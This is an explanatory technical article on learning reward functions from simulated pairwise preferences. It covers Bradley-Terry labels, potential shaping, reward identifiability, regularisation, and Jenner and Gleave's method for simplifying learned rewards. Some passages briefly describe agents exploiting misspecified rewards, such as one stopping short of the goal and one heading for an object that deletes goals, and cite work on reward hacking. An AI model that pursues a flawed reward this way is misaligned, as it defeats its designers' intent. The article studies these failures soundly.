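# Noise and smoothing in reward models learned from synthetic pairwise preferences

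## How a reward function is learned from simulated comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function sets this reward by scoring each step the agent takes. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function by hand, so researchers fit one to people's judgements instead. In a common version of this method, a person watches two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and a neural network learns to give higher reward to the kind of behaviour people pick. Developers of language models use the same technique.

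To test a method for learning rewards from comparisons, researchers often replace the person with a program that compares behaviours using a reward function hidden from the learner. This hidden function is the true reward, and the function that the learner fits to the comparisons is the recovered reward. The two often look different. For example, the true reward may be a single spike, while the recovered reward fluctuates throughout. Some of these fluctuations are errors, but others are harmless.

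### A grid with one goal

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses a 10 by 10 grid, which is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The state is the square where the agent stands. An action is a move to a neighbouring square, or staying put. The reward is 1 at a goal square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

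The return is the sum of rewards along the agent's path, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives after *t* earlier steps is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the episode (one run from start to finish) ends at the goal. An agent that arrives on its second move has a return of 0.9, and one that arrives on its fourth has a return of 0.729. The optimal policy has the highest expected return, so here it takes a shortest route to the goal.

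### The learning loop

The procedure that most later work follows comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, set it out as four phases:

1. **Collect.** The current policy, which starts out random, acts in the environment. The program stores segments of the result, a segment being a short run of consecutive steps. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds.
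2. **Label.** The program draws pairs of segments, and a labeller marks the better one in each pair. A simulated labeller does this by adding up the true reward over each segment and comparing the totals.
3. **Fit.** A network that outputs a reward for every step adjusts its parameters until its own totals predict the labels.
4. **Train.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against the recovered reward. The improved policy produces new segments, and the loop starts again.

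It matters that comparisons are gathered repeatedly during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the beginning, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

The fitting phase needs a rule that turns rewards into predictions about labels. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat{R}(\sigma)$ for the recovered reward summed over the steps of segment $\sigma$, without discounting. The predicted probability that segment 1 beats segment 2 is then

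$$\hat{P}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp \hat{R}(\sigma_1)}{\exp \hat{R}(\sigma_1) + \exp \hat{R}(\sigma_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat{R}(\sigma_1) - \hat{R}(\sigma_2)]\right)}$$

The predicted probability that one segment is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their total predicted rewards. With a gap of 0, each segment has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the segment with the higher total has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, it has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

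Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu \log \hat{P}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + (1-\mu) \log \hat{P}(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\right]$$

Here μ is 1 if the label favours segment 1, 0 if it favours segment 2, and ½ for a tie. If the network gives segment 1 a 73% chance of being preferred, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the label favours segment 1 and 1.31 when it favours segment 2. This is ordinary binary classification, as the *Preference Comparisons* page in the manual for the open-source library imitation points out, with the difference between the segments' total rewards as the classifier's raw score.

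Both formulas use only the total reward of each segment. Jenner and Gleave stored the recovered reward for their grid as a table with one entry per transition, or step from one square to the next. A label that raises a segment's total raises the entry for every step in it equally, whether the step leads into the goal or is in a far corner. Only comparisons with other segments that contain one of those two steps but not the other can give them different rewards.

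### Oracle labels and sampled labels

A simulated labeller can work in two ways. Oracle labels always favour the segment with the higher true total. For sampled labels, the program computes the Bradley-Terry probability from the true reward and then draws the label at random, so that the worse segment sometimes wins. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, cover both with one formula. In its undiscounted form, with $R$ for the true total, it reads

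$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)]\right)}$$

At β = 0 every label is a coin flip. As β grows without limit, the labels become oracle labels.

Sampled labels can be anything from nearly perfect to nearly useless, depending on β and the units of the true reward. If the better segment of some pair wins 90% of the time, halving β lowers that to 75%. Multiplying the true reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that a scaled-up reward makes the random rule nearly deterministic.

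Ties need separate treatment. In the grid with one goal, neither segment reaches the goal in many pairs, so both have a total reward of 0. A sampled label for such a pair is equally likely to favour either segment. The oracle of Christiano and colleagues labelled ties "equal", as does the labeller in the imitation library when the user turns its randomness off. The oracle rule in Lee and colleagues' paper arbitrarily prefers the second segment.

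Randomly sampled labels can carry more information about the reward than noiseless ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited sampled labels reveal the sizes of reward gaps, while unlimited noiseless labels reveal only how the segments rank. If one segment beats another in 73% of repeated draws, the gap between them must be about 1 (with β = 1). A noiseless oracle would give the same answer every time for a gap of 1 or of 100. The result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the Bradley-Terry form.

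Training on oracle labels can also make the rewards grow without limit. Once the recovered reward puts every untied pair in the right order, each doubling of all the rewards lowers the loss further. One job of regularisation is to stop this growth. Regularisation means any penalty or procedure that makes training favour some reward functions over others that fit the labels about equally well. Christiano and colleagues used several kinds.

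Bradley-Terry labels and noiseless labels are both still in use. *MAVRL* (2026) samples Bradley-Terry labels for random segments of fixed length. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, give a fitting method for each type. They use cross-entropy for Bradley-Terry labels and a linear program for noiseless labels, which searches for a reward that satisfies every comparison.

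### Why researchers simulate the labels

Human labels are affordable for a single experiment. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or 36 US dollars at the minimum wage. The cost grows when the experiment is repeated for every new setting, random seed and rival method. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) pairs each of 324 trajectories with every other in its largest data set, which gives 52,326 comparisons. At four seconds each, a person would need 58 hours without a break to label them. A program can label them almost instantly, and another laboratory can reproduce the labels exactly.

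The other advantage of simulated comparisons is that the true reward is known. Researchers can compare the learned reward with the true reward at each step, or train an agent on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it earns. With human labellers, the true reward isn't available for these checks.

Simulated comparisons are less realistic than human ones. Lee and colleagues call evaluation on perfect labellers alone unrealistic, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes access to an oracle as a limiting assumption. But the artificial setting is useful for studying jagged rewards. When a program samples labels by the same formula that the learner assumes, the irregularities cannot be due to people's moods or inattention.

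### Potential shaping

Two reward functions can look quite different and still call for the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward for a step from state *s* to state *s′* by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward never changes which policy is optimal. If episodes end, the final state must have potential 0 for this to hold.

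A short example shows why. The agent starts at S, two moves from the goal. Square M is between S and the goal, and square D is one move from S in the wrong direction. The potential Φ of a square is minus its distance to the goal, so Φ is −2 at S, −1 at M, −3 at D and 0 at the goal. With γ at 0.9, the direct route and a detour compare as follows.

| Route | True rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
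|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, M, goal | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 1.1, 2 | 2.9 |
| S, D, S, M, goal | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.729 | −0.7, 1.2, 1.1, 2 | 2.729 |

Both returns have risen by exactly 2, even though the individual rewards have changed a lot. Each square's potential is added to the sum when the agent arrives and subtracted, at the same discount, when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. A University of Queensland textbook chapter shows that the shaped return equals the old return minus Φ of the starting state. No policy can change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

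Bonuses that are not based on a potential can change which policy is optimal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If every move in the right direction also earns 3 points, a move forward followed by a move back earns a net point. Without discounting, riding back and forth forever then earns more than reaching the goal. A potential-based bonus would subtract the 3 points on the move back.

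### Four sources of apparent noise

Noisy labels may be the cause if the recovered reward for the grid has small positive and negative values scattered across squares where the true reward is 0. When labels are sampled at β = 1, a pair whose true totals differ by 1 gets the wrong label 27% of the time. A flexible model can fit these wrong labels too, by distorting the rewards of the steps in those segments. Sampling more labels for the same pairs averages out this noise, and oracle labels don't introduce it, except when they break ties arbitrarily.

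Even if every label is correct, there may be too few to determine the reward. The grid has 460 possible transitions, 100 that stay put and 360 that move to a neighbouring square. Two hundred yes-or-no answers about total reward cannot determine 460 separate values, so the rest depend on the network's initial weights and on chance variation in training. The problem is worst on squares the policy seldom visits, where, as McKinney and colleagues observe, the data leave the reward largely unconstrained.

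Some changes to a reward function can't be detected with any number of labels of the same kind. Suppose an oracle labels pairs of ten-step segments, with ties left out, and a random amount smaller than 0.05 in size is then added to the reward for each transition. Each segment's total changes by less than 0.5. The totals in each pair originally differed by at least 1, so they keep their order and every label stays the same. The noisy reward therefore fits the data as well as the original. Adding a constant to every step also leaves the labels unchanged when all segments have the same length, which is why Christiano and colleagues shifted their recovered rewards to an average of zero. Such undetectable changes can still make the reward favour the wrong behaviour. If 0.5 is added to every step in the grid, an agent that wanders forever earns a return of 5, while one that goes straight from S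 to the goal earns 1.85.

Harmless shaping changes the rewards without changing the optimal policy. Jenner and Gleave made one deliberately confusing version of their grid by giving the squares random potentials. The picture of the rewards looks like static, but the optimal policy is the same as for the plain goal reward. A learning algorithm may still find the shaped reward harder to learn from. Whether comparisons can detect shaping depends on what the labeller compares. Segments that start and end in different places generally reveal it, because their total rewards shift by different amounts. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of whole episodes cannot detect it if every starting state has the same potential. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) prefer whole episodes to segments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

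Random labels, scarce data, an undetectable change and a random potential can all make a plot jagged in the same way, so the cause can't be identified from the plot alone. The causes call for different responses, and sometimes for none. To distinguish them, researchers have to relabel the same pairs with an oracle, add comparisons, or search for the potential that removes as much of the irregularity as possible. Jenner and Gleave searched for such a potential in their mountain car task, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and judged that the remaining noise was probably real error in the recovered reward.

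## A five-state example of why the fitted reward can zigzag

With only five states, we can find by hand every change to the reward that would be undetectable however many labels we collected. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published experiment.

The example has five squares in a row. The true reward is 1 on the last square and 0 on the others, written (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The learner stores one reward per square, and each segment consists of two neighbouring squares. The four possible segments have true totals of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

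### A change that no comparison can detect

Adding (*c*, −*c*, *c*, −*c*, *c*) to the rewards, for any number *c*, leaves the total of every segment unchanged, because each segment contains one square that gains *c* and one that loses *c*. With *c* = 1 the rewards become (1, −1, 1, −1, 2), and the four totals are still 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model therefore makes the same prediction for every pair under both rewards, so the zigzag fits the labels exactly as well as the true rewards do, however many labels there are.

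Adding a constant to every state's reward also leaves the gaps unchanged, since all the segments have the same length. Together, the two changes give every reward that reproduces the true gaps, which are those of the form (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* + 1), where *a* and *b* can be any numbers.

Sliding a segment one square to the right drops its first square and adds the square two places after it, so its total changes by the difference between those two squares. Comparisons therefore link square 1 to squares 3 and 5, and square 2 to square 4, but never link an odd square to an even one. Longer segments leave the fitted reward more freedom. If every segment covers ten squares, the labels link only squares that are ten apart, and adding any pattern that repeats every ten squares leaves every comparison unchanged. Discounting within segments doesn't remove this freedom. With γ = 0.9, adding a zigzag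 proportional to (1, −1.11, 1.23, −1.37, 1.52) to the five rewards still leaves every comparison unchanged.

The zigzag can change what an agent does. With *c* = −1, the rewards are (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0). If the task never ends and the agent can stay where it is, it now does best by stopping on square 4, one short of the goal. The same is true for any *c* below −½.

The size of the zigzag in the fitted reward depends on where training starts. When ordinary gradient descent fits a table of rewards, each label raises both squares of one segment by some amount and lowers both squares of the other by the same amount. These steps don't change the alternating sum (square 1 minus square 2 plus square 3, and so on), so a table that starts with random values keeps its initial alternating sum throughout training. A neural network shares parameters between states, so its zigzag can change during training,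 but the labels still don't favor a smaller one.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, describe the same problem in matrix form. Their method learns a policy directly from comparisons, without a reward function, but the same algebra applies here. Each comparison is a row of numbers, with 1 for each square in the preferred segment, −1 for each square in the other, and 0 elsewhere. The row for "squares 4 and 5 beat squares 1 and 2" is (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying this row by the zigzag entry by entry and adding the results gives 0, as it does for every other row. The changes that give 0 for all rows form the null space of the matrix and have no effect on the loss. Hejna and colleagues point out that a data set usually has far fewer comparisons than the task has state-action pairs, so the null space is rarely empty in practice.

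More varied segments can remove the zigzag. If the agent sometimes stays on square 1 for two steps, that segment's total is twice square 1's reward. Comparing it with the segment from square 1 to square 2 gives the difference in reward between an odd and an even square, which fixes *c*. In a large task, though, the policy may never produce the segments needed to remove the zigzag.

### Using a penalty to choose

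When many rewards fit equally well, regularisation determines which one the learner picks. Suppose the learner has enough sampled labels to know the gaps exactly, and picks the reward of the form (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* + 1) with the smallest penalty. The result depends on whether the penalty is the sum of the absolute rewards, the squared rewards, the absolute jumps between neighbouring squares, or the squared jumps. The table shows the results when the true reward is a spike and when it is a ramp, (0, 1, 2, 3, 4).

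| Penalty | Result for the spike (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | Result for the ramp (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rewards | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | Tie between all (−2, *x*, 0, *x* + 2, 2) with *x* from −2 to 0 |
| Absolute jumps | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) plus any constant | Tie between all (0, *x*, 2, *x* + 2, 4) with *x* from 0 to 2, plus any constant |
| Squared rewards | (−1/3, 0, −1/3, 0, 2/3) | (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) |
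| Squared jumps | (−1/4, 0, −1/4, 0, 3/4) plus any constant | (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) plus any constant |

For the spike, the absolute rewards add up to 2|*a*| + 2|*b*| + |*a* + 1|. The best *b* is 0. Lowering *a* below 0 shrinks the last term, but the first term grows twice as fast, so the best *a* is also 0, which recovers the true reward. The squared rewards add up to 2*a*² + 2*b*² + (*a* + 1)², which is smallest at *b* = 0 and *a* = −1/3. Squaring penalizes one large value heavily compared with several small ones, so cutting the spike to 2/3 and putting −1/3 on two states where the true reward is 0 lowers the penalty from 1 to 2/3. Gradient descent on a table that starts at zero reaches the same reward without an explicit penalty, if the labels fix the gaps.

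Only the difference *d* = *a* − *b* affects the jumps. Three of them have size |*d*| and the last has size |1 + *d*|. The sum of absolute jumps, 3|*d*| + |1 + *d*|, is smallest at *d* = 0, so penalizing it keeps the flat stretch flat. The sum of squared jumps, 3*d*² + (1 + *d*)², is smallest at *d* = −1/4. Penalizing this sum is meant to smooth the reward, but it adds a zigzag where the true reward is flat because that makes the last jump smaller.

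The ramp reverses the ranking. Its jumps have sizes |1 − *d*|, |1 + *d*|, |1 − *d*| and |1 + *d*|. Their squares add up to 4 + 4*d*², so the squared-jump penalty is smallest at *d* = 0 and recovers the ramp up to a constant. The absolute jumps add up to 4 for every *d* between −1 and 1, so the absolute-jump penalty is the same for the even slope and a staircase such as (0, 0, 2, 2, 4). The absolute-reward penalty has a similar tie. The squared-reward penalty also recovers the ramp, but only because this ramp's average reward is the same over odd and even states.

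The absolute penalties suit rewards with few non-zero values or few jumps, and the squared-jump penalty suits an even slope. But a penalty can fail even when the true reward has the shape it suits. If the spike is on the second square, the true reward (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) produces the same labels as (0, 0, 0, −1, 0) and ties with it on both absolute penalties, so neither penalty can distinguish them. If the ramp has only four squares, the squared-jump penalty turns its equal steps of 1 into steps of 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3, though this distortion shrinks as the ramp gets longer. Jenner and Gleave's sparsity and smoothness costs resemble the two absolute penalties, but Jenner and Gleave use them to choose between potential shapings of a reward that has already been trained.

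Hejna and colleagues also use a penalty to choose between equal fits, but theirs favours policies that stay close to actions in the data. Their smallest example has three actions, and the labels compare only the first two. If those two win equally often, a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action that no label covers. To favour the first policy, their regulariser gives less weight to the losing segment's score.

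### What random labels add

So far the gaps have been exact. With sampled labels, the learner has to estimate them from counts. As before, a label is right 73% of the time at a true gap of 1 and is a coin flip for a tie. If one segment wins *n*₁ comparisons and the other wins *n*₂, the loss for that pair is lowest when the fitted gap is

$$\log\frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

as Hejna and colleagues derive. A split of 73 to 27 gives a gap of 0.99, close to the true value of 1. But 100 labels seldom split so neatly. If *p* is the probability that the first segment wins and *n* is the number of labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately

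$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 100 labels this is 0.23 for a true gap of 1 and 0.20 for a tie.

In the five-square row, such errors show up directly as bumps in the fitted reward. Suppose the learner has 100 labels for each of the three pairs of overlapping segments. The segment on squares 2 and 3 truly ties with the segment on squares 1 and 2, but if 55 of their 100 labels favour squares 2 and 3, the fitted reward is 0.2 higher on square 3 than on square 1. The true reward is 0 on both squares, so the bump is a fifth as high as the true spike.

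More labels shrink these bumps but not the zigzag. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 10,000 per pair.

Labels are less informative when the true reward is sparse, meaning 0 almost everywhere, because many pairs of segments tie. In the five-square row, three of the six possible pairs tie. In a row of 100 squares with one reward at the end, 98% do. Each label on a tied pair is a coin flip that pushes the two fitted totals apart in a random direction, although a long run of such labels would split about evenly and show that the totals are equal. On the ramp, the segment totals are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so every gap is at least 2 and every label is right at least 88% of the time. Statistical theory gives sparse models some advantages, but there "sparse" means that many features are irrelevant, not that most rewards are 0.

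### Oracle labels and the missing scale

In the row, an oracle always prefers the segment that contains the last square. No label goes the other way, so *n*₂ is 0 and the formula above gives an infinite gap.

A penalty keeps the recovered reward finite, but then the penalty sets the scale. Take three oracle labels in favour of the last segment, and fit some multiple *G* of the reward (−1/3, 0, −1/3, 0, 2/3). The learner minimises

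$$3\log\left(1+e^{-G}\right)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}G^2$$

where the second term is the sum of squared rewards times a weight λ. With λ = 0.1 the best *G* is about 2.2, and with λ = 0.01 it is about 4.0. The true gap is 1, and it appears nowhere in the calculation. Multiplying the true reward by 50 would leave both answers unchanged.

Having only a few sampled labels can cause the same problem. If a pair with a true gap of 1 has five labels, there is a 21% chance that all five favour the better segment, which again makes the fitted gap infinite. With ten labels, the chance is about 4%.

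### Changes that preferences detect and optimal policies ignore

Potential shaping reverses the pattern. It leaves the optimal policy alone, but segment comparisons can detect it. Suppose there is no discounting, and a segment visits the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The potentials in the middle cancel, as they did for the two routes to the goal, so the segment's total changes by

$$\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

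that is, the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

In the row example, we attach rewards to moves and let Φ be minus the distance to the last square. Shaping then adds 2 to the total for a segment that walks from square 1 to square 3 and subtracts 2 for one that walks back. Under the true reward both totals are 0, so a sampled label is a coin flip. After shaping, the gap is 4 and the labeller prefers the forward walk 98% of the time. Shaping has made the labels nearly deterministic while leaving the set of optimal policies unchanged.

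With a discount factor γ below 1, the effect of shaping depends on whether the labeller discounts rewards within the segment. If it does, Skalse and colleagues show that the total changes by γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). Many simulated labellers don't discount, even though the agent does. The intermediate potentials then don't fully cancel, and the total changes by Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) minus (1 − γ) times the sum of the potentials at *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Shaping that leaves the agent's optimal policy unchanged can therefore affect the labels in a way that depends on the whole path.

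Shaping changes how two-square segments compare but not the optimal policy. The zigzag leaves those comparisons unchanged but can make the agent stop short of the goal. A recovered reward can therefore predict every label and still lead to bad behaviour, or get many labels wrong and still lead to ideal behaviour.

### What comparisons determine in general

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much a learner can infer about a reward from each kind of data. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a known discount factor, and unlimited data from exactly the process the learner assumes. A reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The main results below exclude rewards for transitions that can never occur.

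| What the learner observes | What it determines about the reward |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of all possible segments | The exact reward for every transition |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state | The reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of all possible segments | At best, the reward up to a positive scale factor; in some tasks, little more than the ranking of single steps |
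| A policy that takes better actions more often, by a softmax rule | The reward up to potential shaping and to shifting reward between possible next states without changing its average |
| A policy that takes every optimal action with some probability | Only which actions are optimal |

The first row seems to contradict the five-square example. The explanation lies in the words "all possible segments", which include segments of different lengths, down to a segment with no steps at all. In the proof, the labeller compares a single transition with an empty segment, whose total is 0. If *P* is the probability that the transition wins, its reward is

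$$R=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

This fixes every reward separately, so neither a zigzag nor a constant shift can go undetected. Real data sets don't contain comparisons with an empty segment, and most use segments of one fixed length. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of minimum and maximum segment lengths as an open question, and the five-square row is one case of it.

Varying segment length also helps in practice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reduces the problem of constant shifts by using pairs in which one segment ends earlier than the other. Adding a constant *k* to the reward at each step adds 2*k* to the total for a two-step segment but only *k* for a one-step segment, so the shift can now affect the labels.

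Comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to a kind of potential shaping, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In a discounted task that never ends, even adding a constant to the reward is harmless, because it amounts to giving every state the same potential.

Noiseless labels can fail even with unlimited data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves this with two kinds of example. In the first, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, but worse if it is 9. A noiseless labeller ranks the outcomes in the same order in both cases (prize, then 0, then the loss), so its labels can't show which action is optimal.

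The second kind of example has no randomness and depends only on the segments being too short. Suppose the agent can end the episode directly with a reward of −1, or take a two-step detour. In one case each detour step has a reward of −0.4, and in the other −0.6. A noiseless labeller that compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases. But the whole detour has a total reward of −0.8 in the first case and −1.2 in the second, so it is the better route only in the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* extends the construction to any fixed segment length.

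A learner could in principle use Bradley-Terry noise to tell the two prizes apart, because wrong labels are slightly more common when the gap is smaller. But it would need many thousands of labels for this one pair. At β = 1, about one label in 8,100 is wrong when a prize of 9 competes with the safe outcome, and about one in 60,000 is wrong when the prize is 11. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between gambles, rather than between outcomes, would also supply the missing information about relative sizes.

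An optimal policy only weakly constrains the reward, as the last row of the table shows. We can build a different reward with the same optimal policies by first assigning any value to each state. We then choose the rewards so that each optimal action's reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to equals the value of the current state, and every other action has a lower total. In the five-square row, walking straight to the goal is optimal under almost any pattern of rewards along the way, provided that the other moves earn little enough.

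A policy that mixes good and bad actions by a softmax rule reveals more, because the proportions show how much worse the bad actions are. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the basic result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that such choices determine rewards up to a state-dependent potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general state and action spaces. Suitably varied segment comparisons also determine the potential, which these policies never do.

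All the results for sampled labels depend on knowing how noisy the labeller is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model determines rewards up to a constant only because it fixes the noise in advance. If a model must also learn the noise, doubling both the rewards and the noise changes no prediction. They restore the scale with two extra labels per item, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves a related result for several labellers of unknown reliability. If the comparisons connect all the trajectories and the labellers' work overlaps enough, the labels determine the trajectories' total rewards up to a constant and a common scale, but not how each total is divided among the trajectory's steps.

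Recent work often accepts this ambiguity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes all the rewards that would produce the same distribution of answers, then works out which guarantees hold for all of them. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train robot controllers on labels from a simulated labeller. They treat the recovered reward as a stand-in that produces the same preferences as the true one, and don't claim to have found the true reward.

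## Gridworld and mountain car: simplifying a noisy learned reward

Shaping can make a learned reward look noisy. To see what is underneath, Jenner and Gleave search for the potential that makes the reward as simple as possible, then plot the result. They presented the method at a workshop in 2021 and posted the paper in 2022. The work grew out of an earlier study in which Gleave and two other colleagues tried to interpret learned rewards with general-purpose tools.

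### Reading learned rewards with general tools

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied methods for explaining neural networks to reward models. Researchers usually check a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. If the agent fails, its behaviour doesn't show whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training. Michaud et al. also expected goals to be easier to understand than behaviour. They borrowed an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the driver's turns but knows that the car will end up at the airport.

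Each reward network in these experiments was trained to reproduce the true reward for every step of an expert's play, which ought to be much easier than learning from comparisons. One task was an 11 by 11 grid, drawn as a greyscale picture, with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network received pictures of the grid before and after a move. The true reward is 1 if the agent in the second picture covers a square where the first picture showed a goal, and 0 otherwise.

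The researchers computed how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The network depended almost entirely on the later picture, which isn't enough to apply the true rule. They guessed that it had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if the later picture shows a goal anywhere and 1 otherwise, and confirmed this with hand-made pictures. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, although the agent stood on the first.

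In a grid that always has two goals, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values for everything else. An agent trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching it. This learned reward would fail badly in a grid with an object that deletes every goal, because the agent would head straight for the object.

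Noise in the output also predicted behaviour poorly. In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when Michaud and colleagues hid the display. In Breakout, where the model tracked the ball, hiding the score did not change the output. They then trained agents in all four settings and measured the true return.

| Game | Agent trained on the true reward | Agent trained on the learned reward | Second as a share of the first |
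|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the score lowered every return, even for agents trained on the true reward, so some of the drop was not due to the reward model. Relative to those agents, agents trained on the noisy Seaquest reward did better than agents trained on the clean one. The figures have no error ranges, and the 58% may be partly due to luck, but they show no sign that the noise did much damage.

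Michaud and colleagues saw a problem in how general tools treat every change in a reward model's output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive number changes every output but doesn't affect behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states barely changes the outputs but can change behaviour completely.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

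Jenner and Gleave's method makes use of this structure. It starts once training is over and needs nothing from the learned reward *r* except its value for any given transition. The user picks a class of rewards that count as equivalent to *r*, and a cost *J* that stands for how hard a reward is to read. The search then looks for the cheapest member of the class:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \,\sim\, r} J(\hat r)$$

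In the experiments, the class contains every potential shaping of *r*, so the search only has to find a potential Φ. In the grid, Φ is a table with one number per square. In mountain car, it is a small neural network, or a linear function where that is enough. Gradient descent adjusts Φ while the learned reward stays frozen. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is also harmless, but Jenner and Gleave kept the scale fixed because their plots work at any scale. If the search could rescale rewards, it could also reduce either of their objectives to almost zero by shrinking every reward.

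The sparsity cost is the average size of the rewards themselves, and the smoothness cost is the average size of the change from one step to the next:

$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\,[f(r_t)] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\,[f(r_t - r_{t+1})]$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *f*(*x*) is either |*x*| or log(1 + |*x*|). Counting the non-zero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent can't optimize a count, and a noisy learned reward is almost never exactly zero.

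The logarithmic cost is lower when the same total reward is concentrated in fewer, larger values. One reward of 1, two of 0.5 and ten of 0.1 all add 1 to the absolute cost, but they add 0.69, 0.81 and 0.95 respectively to the logarithmic cost. The logarithmic cost is harder to minimise, however. If Φ is a table or a linear function, the absolute costs are convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This guarantee does not hold for the logarithmic costs, or for the absolute costs if Φ is a neural network.

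Neither cost is meant to define simplicity. For example, a reward that takes one value in one region and another everywhere else is easy to understand but not sparse. Jenner and Gleave suggest running the search with several costs and letting the user choose among the results.

Jenner and Gleave's search, unlike a penalty applied during training, preserves the learned reward's optimal policy. It therefore can't undo the effect of a wrong label, and an agent that perfectly optimised the simplified reward would make the same mistakes as one that perfectly optimised the original.

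The reward with the lowest absolute sparsity cost isn't always the one a person would have written. For example, in a row of three squares, A, B and the goal, moving from B to the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. With γ at 0.9, the search can minimize the cost by setting Φ to 0.9 on A and 1 on B.

| Transition | True reward | Cheapest equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
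| Stay on A | 0 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.19 |
| Stay on B | 0 | −0.10 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0 |
| Total size | 1 | 0.38 |

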